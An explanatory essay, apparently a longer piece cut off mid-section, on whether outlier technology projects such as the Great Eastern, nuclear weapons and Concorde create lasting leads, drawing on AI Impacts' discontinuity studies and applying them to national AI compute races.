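# Do One-Off Outlier Projects Create Lasting Capability Leads or Isolated Spikes?

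## What an outlier project is and how its lead is measured

An outlier project is a single effort whose result is far above its field's trend at the time. Usually someone has spent far more than normal on it. The British steamship *Great Eastern*, built in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, produced an explosive more than two thousand times as powerful by weight as the best chemical one. The size of such a leap is fairly easy to establish. It is harder to tell whether the builder gained a position that rivals could not reach for years or only a curiosity that the field ignored and later overtook.

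Governments now face this question over artificial intelligence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its *Recommendations*, asks Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that equals or beats people at every kind of mental work. The White House (2025) drew the same comparison when it launched the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up science with AI. On its *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* website, the White House says that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the nuclear comparison throughout official rhetoric, policy debate and press coverage, and thinks it is misdirecting policy. The AI developer Anthropic holds that the United States and its allies start from a position of great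 strength and should above all avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

How much a lead matters depends largely on how capability grows with resources. In the OpenAI study *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether a nation with ten times an adversary's AI computing resources could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace, but they leave the question open. They reason that if capability rises gradually with resources, a country that is behind can safely wait. If it rises abruptly, even a small lead may decide the contest, and the weaker side has more reason to strike before that happens. The extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world.

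AI Impacts, a research group that looks to the history of technology for evidence about AI, began collecting cases of sudden technological leaps to learn how likely AI was to make one. Grace (2015), writing for the group, explained why this matters for forecasting. Forecasters who expect gradual progress can extrapolate from its present speed or watch how quickly automation replaces workers. These indicators are much less useful if progress comes abruptly.

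### Spike, lasting lead, faster field

A leap can end as a spike, meaning nobody repeats it or builds on it, and the field returns to its old path or stands still. The *Great Eastern* is an example. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

A builder has a lasting lead, as distinct from a lasting record, only while it keeps advancing at least as fast as its rivals. A builder that sets a record and then stops has a head start, which, however long, starts shrinking immediately if anyone is following.

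The project may also leave the whole field advancing faster without giving the leader a lasting lead, because rivals can benefit from its work. Diffusion is the spread of a leader's methods or results to rivals through publication, hiring, copying or theft. A spillover is a benefit to firms, regions or industries that did not pay for the project. A government that funds a leap may advance the technology, but if its rivals speed up as much as it does, its position relative to them does not improve.

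These outcomes look alike on the day a project sets a record, because in each case the chart ends with one point far above the trend line. Researchers can distinguish them only from later results. The size of a leap is therefore weak evidence about its consequences, though it is the part researchers can measure most directly.

### Sizing a leap in years

Tons and kilotons are no help in comparing a ship with a bomb. AI Impacts (2019) therefore converts every leap into time, by asking how long the earlier trend would have needed to deliver the same progress. A jump sized in this way is a discontinuity. The researchers pick a measure, such as the longest bridge span, and collect the best known figure at each date. They judge whether progress so far looks linear (the same amount added each year) or exponential (the same percentage added each year), and in which year the current trend began.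 The average progress between the first and last points of that stretch gives the yearly rate. The size then follows:

*years of discontinuity = (new progress ÷ yearly progress on the old trend) − years since the last data point*

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives a simple linear example in which the record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Because of this subtraction, the method doesn't count delayed progress as a discontinuity, such as a century without progress followed by a century's worth at once. For an exponential trend, one counts progress in doublings instead of units.

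AI Impacts treats ten years as the threshold for a substantial discontinuity and a hundred years for a large one. It also calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges, without a formula, that it clearly departs from an established trend rather than being another irregular point in thin or noisy data. The group chose its 38 trends largely because they seemed likely to contain discontinuities, so the frequency of discontinuities in that collection is at best an upper bound for technology in general.

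### What the bomb was worth

Explosives are the most famous case. Their power is usually measured by the relative effectiveness factor, the number of kilograms of TNT that have the same explosive effect as one kilogram of the explosive. Grace (2020) reports that this factor rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 in 1945 with the first nuclear weapons.

If the old trend was linear, a rise of 1.5 in 1,000 years works out to 0.0015 a year. The bomb added 4,498, which would have taken just under three million years at that rate.

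Now suppose the growth was exponential. Going from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 is a 2,250-fold increase, or about 11.1 doublings, which would take about 5,600 years at that rate. The years between the last chemical record and the bomb are too few to affect either result.

The published figure, in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014), is around 7,000 years on an exponential trend. Rounding can account for the difference. The group's data cover 1,142 years, from 800 to 1942, and Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that in 1940 nobody had yet made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. If we assume the best chemical explosive was 1.8 times as effective as TNT, each doubling takes about 620 years and the result is almost exactly 7,000 years. Grace's other 2015 post gives 6,000.

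| Assumed trend before the bomb | Earlier rate | Size of the leap |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.5 to 2 in 1,000 years | 0.0015 a year | about 3 million years |
| Exponential, 0.5 to 2 in 1,000 years | one doubling in 500 years | about 5,600 years |
| Exponential, 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,142 years | one doubling in about 620 years | about 7,000 years |
| Exponential, leaving out early gunpowder, as calculated by AI Impacts | not stated | over 3,000 years |

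Reducing one input by a tenth and slightly lengthening the period adds 1,400 years to the estimate, while changing the shape of the trend multiplies it by more than 500. AI Impacts says that a linear trend, or an exponential one without gunpowder, would still give "over three thousand years". The linear estimate is far above that minimum, and Grace had already warned that a linear trend produces a far more extreme result. The record contains only two doublings in a millennium, which is too little growth to show which curve it followed.

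The bomb was a large discontinuity on any of these assumptions, since every row of the table is at least thirty times the hundred-year threshold, but the size of its lead is much less certain. For the *Great Eastern*, even the classification depends on which of two reasonable curves is used for the earlier trend. Grace puts the ship about 400 years ahead if ship size was growing exponentially. But the warships she used as a stand-in for the general trend had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens toward a vertical line, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early.

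The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of curve. Explosive power per kilogram leapt in 1945, but power per dollar seems to have stayed flat or fallen. AI Impacts estimates, in 2014 dollars, that a ton of TNT cost around $10,500 in 1920, while an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the first nine bombs. These figures are rough, and the comparison favors TNT because its price covers only the explosive, while the atomic price covers a whole bomb. Still, a general with a fixed budget could not clearly buy more destruction in 1946 than before, although a single aircraft could now carry far more of it.

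Explosives kept improving faster than they had before the bomb, so the bomb was not an isolated spike. By 1960, according to Grace, the best explosive was five million times as powerful as TNT. That is a further factor of about 1,100 in fifteen years, or one doubling every eighteen months, whereas chemists had needed centuries. The curve tracks the best explosive in the world regardless of who owned it, so it doesn't show whether the United States kept its lead.

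### The same yardstick applied to AI

A training run is the long computation in which an AI model learns from data. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the field, finds that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and sees economic reasons to keep runs under roughly nine months. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a computer multiplying or adding two numbers (Filan 2024, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*). Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

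Raw compute is a poor basis for comparing training runs from different years because algorithms improve. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying raw compute by the gains from better algorithms. If new algorithms reach the same result with half the compute, a run that uses as much raw compute as before has twice the effective compute.

The same leap equals fewer years of progress in a field that grows faster. In earlier Epoch AI work, which Berg and Ho use as their baseline, training compute grows fourfold a year, doubling every six months. That is a thousand times the pace of chemical explosives. A 2,250-fold leap, which equals 5,600 years of progress in explosives, would equal about five and a half years in AI compute. To reach even the ten-year threshold, a training run would need about a million times the compute expected from the trend at its date. The American national project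 that Berg and Ho imagine would be about two years ahead of trend, which is too little to count as a substantial discontinuity on AI Impacts' scale.

It could still be a formidable lead. Counting years of earlier progress measures how surprising a result is given the past trend. But an owner who wants an advantage cares about the distance from rivals, and in AI those distances are short.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

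A lead can be measured in several ways, which people often use interchangeably. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, distinguishes three. The capability gap is the difference in ability between leader and follower at one moment. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped advancing.

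Suppose a leader has 100 points on some scale of ability, a follower has 94, and each gains a point a month. The capability gap is six points. The calendar lag is six months, because the leader passed 94 six months ago. If the leader then stopped and the follower kept gaining a point a month, catching up would also take six months. But some of the follower's gains came from copying, and there is less left to copy as the gap narrows. If the follower averages only half a point a month after the leader stops, catching up takes a year, twice the calendar lag.

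Gan's illustrative scenario uses the same two numbers, a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, both taken from another group's judgments rather than from measurement. Catch-up time can also be shorter than the lag. In the same model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in only 4.4 months.

Outlier projects increase the difference between the measures. Suppose two rivals are both at 94 and one jumps to 100 overnight. The gap is again six points, and a follower gaining a point a month still needs six months to close it. But the calendar lag is only one day, because the leader was at 94 the day before. If the leader then stays at 100, the lag grows by a day each day while the gap shrinks, reaching about six months just before the follower catches up. Calendar lag alone would therefore make a shrinking lead look like a growing one. Catch-up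 time is more useful after a one-off leap, but it is also the hardest measure to observe because leaders seldom stop improving.

Published comparisons of AI models mostly report calendar lags. Some compare the best closed models with open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and others compare countries. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put China's top models "several months or more" behind the American frontier. Even if he is right, we can't tell from that lag how long American developers could go without improving their models before losing first place.

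## What followed ten large leaps in technology

Technological leaps equal to more than a century of earlier progress are rare, but AI Impacts found enough of them to compare what happened next. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They pursued the ones they could find data for and left around fifty unfinished.

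AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more. It counted 88 such jumps from 63 events, but many of the records were sparse or noisy. Only ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century. Grace, who reported the results in April 2020, thought corrections might change one or two items on this list of ten and would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three.

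On average, these large robust jumps made up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend but 14% of its total progress. In trends with at least one such jump, they accounted for 38% of the progress. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, both shares of progress are probably too high for technology in general.

### Jumps and changes of pace

In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once. In 14 of those 15, a sharp change coincided with a jump. So at least 14 of the 20 trends with a jump also had a sharp change in rate, compared with at most one of the 18 trends without a jump. Grace concludes that anyone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress, but calls this a quick observation that someone should check.

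Aircraft speed is a clear example of progress speeding up after a large leap. The record had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, beat it by 19 years' worth of progress. The record then rose by 129 miles per hour a year. Land speed records are an exception. Their growth rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, but no single record was ten years ahead of the long-run linear trend.

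The method probably explains part of the link between jumps and faster progress. When a field speeds up, AI Impacts generally starts a new trend only at the third point of the faster stretch. Until then, researchers compare each new record with the old, slow rate, so the first step of any strong acceleration is likely to register as a jump. In such cases the jump is the first part of the faster progress rather than its cause.

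Whether the growth of bridge spans sped up also depends on the choice of curve. The longest span grew by about 12 feet a year between 1826 and 1929, and by about 45 feet a year between the opening of New York's George Washington Bridge in 1931 and that of Japan's Akashi Kaikyo Bridge in 1998. But in percentage terms, growth slowed from about 1.1% a year to 0.9%.

### The ten leaps

| Leap | Size in years of earlier progress | Main cause | What came after |
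|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | about 9,000 | Building on a much larger scale | Four taller pyramids in about a century, then no new record for nearly 4,000 years |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | about 400 | Building on a much larger scale | No larger ship for about forty years, by many measures |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | 2,085 | Telegraph lines became long enough to cross the ocean | Failed within weeks |
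| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | 1,335 | A better cable, after years of fundraising | Permanent service |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | Range bought at the expense of accuracy and payload | No higher shot until 1942, and then by a rocket |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | Aircraft range reached the width of the ocean | Record speed rose almost fifteenfold by 1974 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | 132 | Larger scale, with a new theory of design | A longer span opened in 1937 |
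| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | about 7,000 | New physics | Explosive power rose much faster than before |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | about 500 | Rocket range reached the width of the ocean | Later missiles were little faster |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | 140 | New physics | Progress about fourteen times as fast |

Grace discusses causes case by case, so grouping them takes some judgment. In some cases, people paid for more size or reach. In others, a technology that had been improving steadily crossed a threshold, or scientists discovered that something they had not expected was physically possible.

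### Paying for size

Before the Pyramid of Djoser, the height of the tallest known structure had risen from 5 to 13 meters in about seven thousand years. According to the World History Encyclopedia, Djoser's architect, Imhotep, reached 62 meters by stacking six stone mastabas, the flat-topped tombs Egyptians already built. The next four pyramids to set a height record raised it to 146.5 meters within about a century.

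The Egyptians were building much smaller pyramids by the Fifth Dynasty and had effectively stopped by the end of the Sixth, according to Dig Labs' *Why Did Later Egyptian Civilizations Never Replicate Pyramids With the Same Scale*. Nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, or more than a fifth taller until the Eiffel Tower in 1889. But the tallest pyramid came at the end of a series of record holders. The pyramid that made the original leap lost the record to the pyramid at Meidum after about forty years, according to the dates in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights*. The large pyramids came from a burst of building that lasted a century, and the Egyptians never repeated that whole program.

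The Paris Gun is closer to an isolated spike. German forces used it in 1918 to shell Paris from about 75 miles away, and its shells reached an altitude of 42.3 kilometers. Grace's summary gives the earlier altitude record as around one mile, but the 227-year estimate is based on 17 kilometers, the height attributed to a German naval gun of 1914. Using the 17-kilometer figure, the Paris Gun's altitude was about two and a half times the earlier record.

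The design that let the Paris Gun reach a record altitude also made it a less useful weapon. Each shell weighed about 120 kilograms but held only 7 kilograms of explosive, according to the Encyclopedia Astronautica entry *Paris Gun*. Three guns fired 351 shells in five months and killed 256 people, and the entry describes the weapon as a military failure. The guns were only accurate enough to hit a city, and their barrels wore out quickly. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. If so, the jump in the altitude record was mostly due to a wish to frighten Parisians rather than to the state of gunnery.

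The Treaty of Versailles banned the Paris Gun, but the German army still wanted long-range bombardment and turned to rockets in the 1930s as a replacement. This work led to the V-2, which reached 85 kilometers in 1942 and broke the altitude record the gun had held for 24 years, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020).

The George Washington Bridge had a very different sequel. The engineer Othmar Ammann's 1924 design had a main span of about 3,500 feet, more than twice as long as any earlier suspension bridge's, according to Structure magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC*. New York drivers were demanding more roads and bridges. Ammann relied on a theory, not yet confirmed, that the weight of a long deck would help steady it. This allowed a deck with a length-to-thickness ratio of about 350 to 1, when 60 to 1 was normal.

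The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931, and six years later the Golden Gate Bridge exceeded its span by 700 feet. The size of the 1931 leap is uncertain because bridge spans followed no clear curve, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* found that the leap was a discontinuity under each alternative trend it tried.

### Crossing a threshold

The first airplanes were about as fast as the best ocean liners. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine could reach about 30 miles per hour, a speed liners did not average across the Atlantic until 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have made the crossing, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But it could fly nowhere near the required 1,600 miles, so for the next sixteen years aircraft kept getting faster without affecting the transatlantic speed record.

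In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew nonstop across the Atlantic in a modified bomber, averaging 106 knots, about four times the liners' record. A jump like this needs no sudden advance in the underlying technology. Aircraft speed and range had both improved gradually, but speed could not affect the record until aircraft had enough range to make the crossing.

The researchers found no faster crossing until 1937. After that the record climbed quickly, and in 1974 the SR-71, an American spy plane, raised it to 1,569 knots. That was almost fifteen times the record of 55 years earlier. Liners had taken 68 years, from 1841 to 1909, to go from 11 knots to 26.

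With the intercontinental missile, the size of the jump follows from the physics. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts like a thrown stone, so the distance it can cover depends on its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a projectile launched at 45 degrees, the angle that carries it farthest, has a horizontal speed of

*v = √(gR ÷ 2)*

where *R* is the distance it covers and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 meters per second squared. For 1,600 miles, this comes to about 3,550 meters per second, or 6,900 knots. Grace's own estimate is about 7,000. The fastest military crossing in the group's earlier data was by a propeller plane at 288 knots. Any ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic at all was therefore going to beat that record more than twentyfold.

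The Soviet R-7 missile had its first successful test in August 1957. It probably averaged around 10,000 knots, and Grace estimates that it cut the minimum time for a weapon to travel between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. An observer who knew how fast rockets were improving could have predicted a jump of roughly this size.

The same physics helps explain why the record then leveled off. Most missiles follow the path that uses the least fuel, so they take similar times over similar distances. Modern missiles are not much faster than the early ones may have been, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*. Nobody went back to relying on bombers alone, so the leap raised delivery speed permanently, but little further growth followed. This result fits neither an isolated spike nor an accelerating field.

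Telegraphy already worked on land when engineers laid the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic in 1858. The cable took more than 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message from Queen Victoria, and any message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. For a 140-character message, the length AI Impacts chose, the cable was about 32 times as fast as the best ship. The cable failed after six weeks, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*.

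The American businessman Cyrus Field, who led all five attempts between 1857 and 1866, then struggled to find backers until 1864. The next cable snapped in 1865 after the crew had laid more than a thousand miles of it. In 1866, Field's company used the *Great Eastern* to lay a cable that provided permanent service and sent a short message about 78 times as fast as the first cable. This was a larger improvement as a multiple than the first cable had been, but it counts for fewer years of progress because the first cable had already steepened the trend.

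### New physics

A superconductor is a material that carries electricity without resistance when it is cold enough. The first one discovered, mercury, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin, about four degrees above absolute zero. By 1973 physicists had found a material that worked at 23.2 kelvin, and the accepted theory implied a limit of about 30 kelvin.

In 1986 two researchers found a ceramic that became superconducting at 35 kelvin. The following year a related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, did so at 93 kelvin, and by 1993 the record was above 130 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives the record's rise as 0.41 kelvin a year before these discoveries and 5.7 kelvin a year afterward.

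The 1986 ceramic exceeded the theoretical limit, but by the group's measure it was only 26 years ahead of trend, and that result was not robust. The 140-year jump came from a follow-up discovery that the ceramic made possible. A search for only the biggest leap would therefore have missed the 1986 discovery.

Nuclear weapons also came from a recent discovery in basic physics, but they belong in every group because Grace lists other likely reasons for their leap. Spending rose abruptly, and the bomb crossed a threshold, since a nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.

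### Does the cause predict the aftermath?

Both leaps that depended on new physics led to much faster progress. Where a technology crossed a threshold, people kept the new capability, even though the first cable failed. Of the four leaps in size or reach, all except the George Washington Bridge were followed by long periods without successors of their own kind. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun had none for decades, and the pyramids had none after their first century.

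The researchers also rated most leaps from 0 to 5 for how fundamentally new their approach was, which offers a rough check on this grouping. They gave nuclear weapons and the first cable a 5, and the 1919 flight and the missile a 4. None of the other six scored above 2. The four high-rated leaps all introduced something that people kept using. Results after the low-rated leaps were mixed. The *Great Eastern* remained an isolated case, while a longer bridge soon surpassed the George Washington Bridge.

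The two cables show the limits of such a rule. The first had the highest rating but failed within weeks, while the second had a rating of 1 and provided lasting service. Novelty seems to predict fairly well whether a technology will last, but poorly whether a particular project will. A government deciding whether to fund a single large attempt needs to know whether both are likely to last.

*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) describes a similar sequence, in which the first version of a new technology almost always has very little practical value and the technology then improves very quickly. Korzekwa has not checked rigorously how widely this holds. It fits the cables well, but not the *Great Eastern*, which was a bigger version of something that already existed. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant similarly distinguished ships and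 buildings from lasers and nuclear weapons, and remarked that building height had barely tracked the underlying technology. The participant also suggested that AI might mostly be a scaled-up version of what already exists, but thought that dangerous AI capabilities were too valuable for the comparison with tall buildings to hold.

Ten cases can support only a loose generalization, particularly since anyone sorting them already knows how they turned out. The cases are also not fully independent, because four come from three overlapping measures of transatlantic speed and one leap, the *Great Eastern*, helped to produce another. The oldest trend, used for Djoser's 9,000-year figure, depends on only two structures, five and thirteen meters tall, built thousands of years apart, and Grace doubts the height of the second.

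### Size jumps more often than usefulness

Most of the jumps were in features that are desirable but are not the main reason for making a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, against 0.7 for the other 22. Six trends came closer to measuring what a product was for, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day, and they had two jumps in total, both smaller than a century. The researchers found no jumps in another three trends that also took cost into account, but these were the hardest to measure.

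A narrow measure can make smooth progress look like a leap. The cable's 2,085-year jump was in the speed of a short message across one ocean. When researchers multiplied the amount of information a system could carry by the distance it could carry it, they found no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts has acknowledged but not corrected errors in *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020), though it thinks the conclusion probably still holds.

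The jumps in altitude records also depend on which objects are counted. Counting only those that carried a person excludes the Paris Gun and the V-2. That leaves Yuri Gagarin's 1961 spaceflight as the only robust jump since 1800, 23 years ahead of trend, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022).

Competition may also smooth a trend. While shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner across the Atlantic, the record rose in small steps. Later, when fewer people were trying to set transatlantic speed records, progress came in larger jumps. AI Impacts sees this as weak evidence that jumps are more common where people pay less attention to a measure. The study's two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and errors in an image-recognition contest from 2010 to 2012, measured performance at tasks on which programmers competed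 directly, and neither had a jump of ten years or more.

### Who kept the lead

AI Impacts studied sudden leaps in technology partly because a leap in AI seemed more likely than gradual progress to cause large shifts in power. Its ten cases provide little direct evidence on this, because the trends, like the one for explosives, do not show who held the lead. The researchers planned to note whether each leap led to a "takeover" of its sector by one faction, but they appear to have recorded no answers.

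Altitude is the only measure for which they identify a repeated leader. Every altitude record they found between the balloons of the nineteenth century and the space rockets of the 1950s came from a German military program, first with guns and then with the V-2. Germany lost both wars in which it used these weapons.

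## Why a record goes unrepeated: cost, demand and commercial failure

The *Great Eastern*, the Concorde airliner and the Apollo Moon rocket all worked, yet for decades nobody built anything to match them. The usual explanation is that they cost too much, which can mean either that a project cost more than its builder planned or that too few people wanted the result even at the planned price. Practice may bring costs down, but it helps much less when too few people want the product.

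### When another one is worth building

A builder should order another ship, aircraft or rocket if

*V > C*

where *V* is the value the builder now expects from the additional one and *C* is what it will cost from today onward. Money already spent on the original appears on neither side, because nobody can get it back. An overrun still matters, since it shows that the old estimates were too low and so raises *C*.

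Suppose a company budgets 100 for a ship and spends 200. If 70 of that went on designs, tools and mistakes that it need not pay for again, a second ship should cost about 130. If the company expects the second ship to earn 150, it should build it, even if the first lost money. If it expects 115, the overrun is the reason not to build, because the ship would be worth building at 100 but not at 130. If it expects only 60, the overrun makes no difference, because the ship would not be worth building even at 100. To tell whether the overrun or weak demand prevented a repeat, one can therefore ask whether anyone would have ordered another ship at the originally budgeted price.

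*V* can also fall after the original is finished. One ship may meet most of the demand, or much of the project's value may have come from being first, which a repeat cannot be.

The same rule explains why builders complete projects they would never start again. Once the company has spent 180 of the 200, it should finish the ship if it expects to earn more than the remaining 20. So a completed outlier project, whether a ship or an AI training run costing billions, is poor evidence that its owner would pay for another.

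### The *Great Eastern*

The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* for the Eastern Steam Navigation Company, which had hoped to serve Australia. The company lost its main business in 1852, when the British government gave the mail contracts to a rival that had asked for more money. Brunel then proposed a ship large enough to sail to Australia and back without refueling. The board accepted, and its chairman and several directors resigned, according to History of the Atlantic Cable & Undersea Communications' *Great Eastern*.

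The ship was about 400 years ahead of the earlier trend in warship size on an exponential fit, but only 11 to 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic one. The exponential lead is so long because that curve grows a little over 0.4 percent a year, and at that rate a sixfold increase takes more than four centuries. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* puts the exponential lead at 416 years for tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years for weight.

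For the hyperbola, the researchers found that one divided by the cube of tonnage was falling in nearly a straight line and would reach zero around 1869, when tonnage would become infinite. Because the curve predicts ships of any size by then, a ship launched in 1858 could be at most 11 years early, however large it was. The same reasoning gives a limit of 13 years for weight. These figures are close to the highest the curve allows, so they are a poor measure of how unusual the ship was.

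The *Great Eastern* held the record for length for 41 years (until 1899), for tonnage for 43 years (until 1901) and for passenger capacity for 55 years (until 1913). Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, uses the 41 years as the size of the jump.

Brunel thought the *Great Eastern* would cost about £500,000. The shipbuilder John Scott Russell bid £370,000, which Brunel considered far too low, and the final cost was £750,000, according to *Brunel's SS Great Eastern* (Ramold, 2023). Other figures for the final cost range from £732,000, in a 1932 newspaper article kept by Papers Past, to £900,000, which the auctioneer quoted when he sold the ship. The ship therefore cost about 45% to 80% more than Brunel had estimated.

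Some of the extra money went on getting the ship into the Thames, which took almost three months. World History Encyclopedia's *SS Great Eastern* gives a launch budget of £14,000 and a cost of £120,000, though other accounts put the cost as low as £60,000 or as high as £170,000. A builder who had learned from this launch could probably have saved much of this cost on another ship.

The overrun ruined the original investors, who received £2.50 toward shares in the new Great Ship Company for each £20 share they held. But it also let the new company buy the ship cheaply, for £160,000. The company accepted a bid of £125,000 to fit it out, bringing the total to £285,000, far less than Brunel's original estimate. It could therefore test whether the ship would have been profitable at the planned price.

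The Great Eastern was not profitable. Its owners ran it between Britain and New York instead of to Australia. It had room for 4,000 passengers but carried only 35 paying ones on its first Atlantic crossing, in 1860. The American trip brought in $120,000, when the company had expected $700,000, and running costs were $72,000.

In 1863 the ship made three return trips, carrying 2,700 passengers to New York and 970 back. It filled about 23% of its places on the way out and 8% on the way home. The company lost nearly £20,000 on these voyages, largely because two established lines, Cunard and Inman, were fighting a price war.

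Accidents also hurt the company financially. In 1862 the ship hit a rock near New York, and the repairs cost £70,000, about half of the £142,000 the company owed when it gave up. But even the best outward crossing of 1862, with 1,530 passengers, left more than 60% of the places empty. Grace adds that the ship apparently never filled its cargo holds.

One of Ramold's explanations for the commercial failure of the *Great Eastern* is that the idea was too early, because the large market for ocean travel and bulk shipping that existed by 1900 did not exist in 1858. This fits the dates better than the Suez Canal explanation. Historians often mention the canal because it shortened the route to the East and was too small for the ship, but it opened in 1869, five years after the Great Ship Company had failed, so it can't have caused that failure.

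The *Great Eastern* sold for £25,000 at an auction in February 1864. The buyers had already bought £70,000 of the old company's bonds, which entitled them to part of the proceeds. European Times' *The Sale of the 'Great Eastern' Steamship* put their real cost at about £80,000. The materials alone were worth around £100,000.

The new owners found a job that needed a huge ship, which was laying telegraph cable across the Atlantic. They chartered the ship to a cable company for £50,000 of that company's shares, and workers fitted tanks that could hold 2,490 nautical miles of cable, enough for the crossing. After the ship completed two Atlantic cables in 1866, its owners paid themselves a 70% dividend. The ship later laid cables from France to North America and from Bombay toward Aden.

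In 1867 a French company tried using the *Great Eastern* as a liner again, renting it for £1,000 a month. The company prepared for 4,000 passengers on the return trip from New York, got 191, and went bankrupt. Cable laying did create demand for very large ships, but one ship could meet much of it, and in 1874 a smaller ship built specially for the work entered service. Shipbreakers took the *Great Eastern* apart in 1889 and 1890.

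### Concorde

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build an airliner that would fly at about twice the speed of sound. The treaty set no spending limit and had no cancellation clause. Three years earlier, a British committee had forecast demand for 150 to 500 supersonic airliners by 1970. But the minister who promoted the idea later admitted that his department had not tried to estimate the market, according to *They Meant Well*, a study of failed British government projects (Myddelton, 2007).

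Ministers gave Parliament rising estimates of the cost of development, meaning the design and testing of the aircraft. Most of the figures below come from Hansard (1974), the official record of debates, and the 1967 figure is from Hansard (1967).

| Date of estimate | Development cost in money of the day | Same cost at 1962 prices |
|---|---|---|
| November 1962 | £150–170 million | £150–170 million |
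| 1964 | £275 million | £250 million |
| March 1967 | £500 million | not stated |
| January 1970 | £730 million | £478 million |
| October 1970 | £825 million | £523 million |
| December 1973 | £1,065 million | £575 million |

Inflation explains a large part of the increase in Concorde's estimated cost, but at constant prices the 1973 estimate was still about 3.6 times the middle of the 1962 range. Myddelton reports a story that the Treasury multiplied Concorde's estimates by pi, which would have given a figure slightly too low.

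In 1969 the minister responsible, Tony Benn, blamed the real increase in cost on design changes and on underestimating the work (Hansard, 1969). Engineers had to enlarge the aircraft because the original specification did not meet the airlines' needs. The planned load rose from 90 passengers to 130, and the prototype, pre-production and production aircraft were three quite different machines.

Britain wanted to abandon the project at least four times and France at least three times, but never at the same time. In 1964 British government lawyers warned that pulling out could cost £200 million in damages. As the work advanced, the remaining cost of getting the aircraft flying also fell, which made finishing it more attractive but gave no reason to start another.

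By 1967 airlines had taken options on 74 Concordes, including eight each for Pan American, Air France and the British airline BOAC. An option required only a small deposit, so it was weak evidence of demand. In 1968 the British manufacturer predicted sales of at least 200, even if governments banned supersonic flight over land.

The Boeing 747 entered service in 1970. It carried three times as many people as Concorde, and airlines began to compete more on price than on speed. Most of the airlines with options on Concorde had canceled them by late 1972, and Pan American and TWA followed in January 1973. Pan American complained that Concorde had less range, carried less and cost more to run than the new wide-bodied jets. Noise was another problem, and Concorde could not fly supersonically over Europe.

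Expensive fuel does not explain the original loss of orders, because most of the airlines had already withdrawn when the oil shock began in October 1973. It did make a recovery in demand less likely. The London Review of Books' *love that bird* nevertheless describes the rise in fuel prices as the last straw for the airlines.

The manufacturers built 20 Concordes, including six prototype and development aircraft. They sold only nine, all to the state airlines of Britain and France, which later took five unsold aircraft for token sums. Each airline operated seven, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *When Concorde first took flight*.

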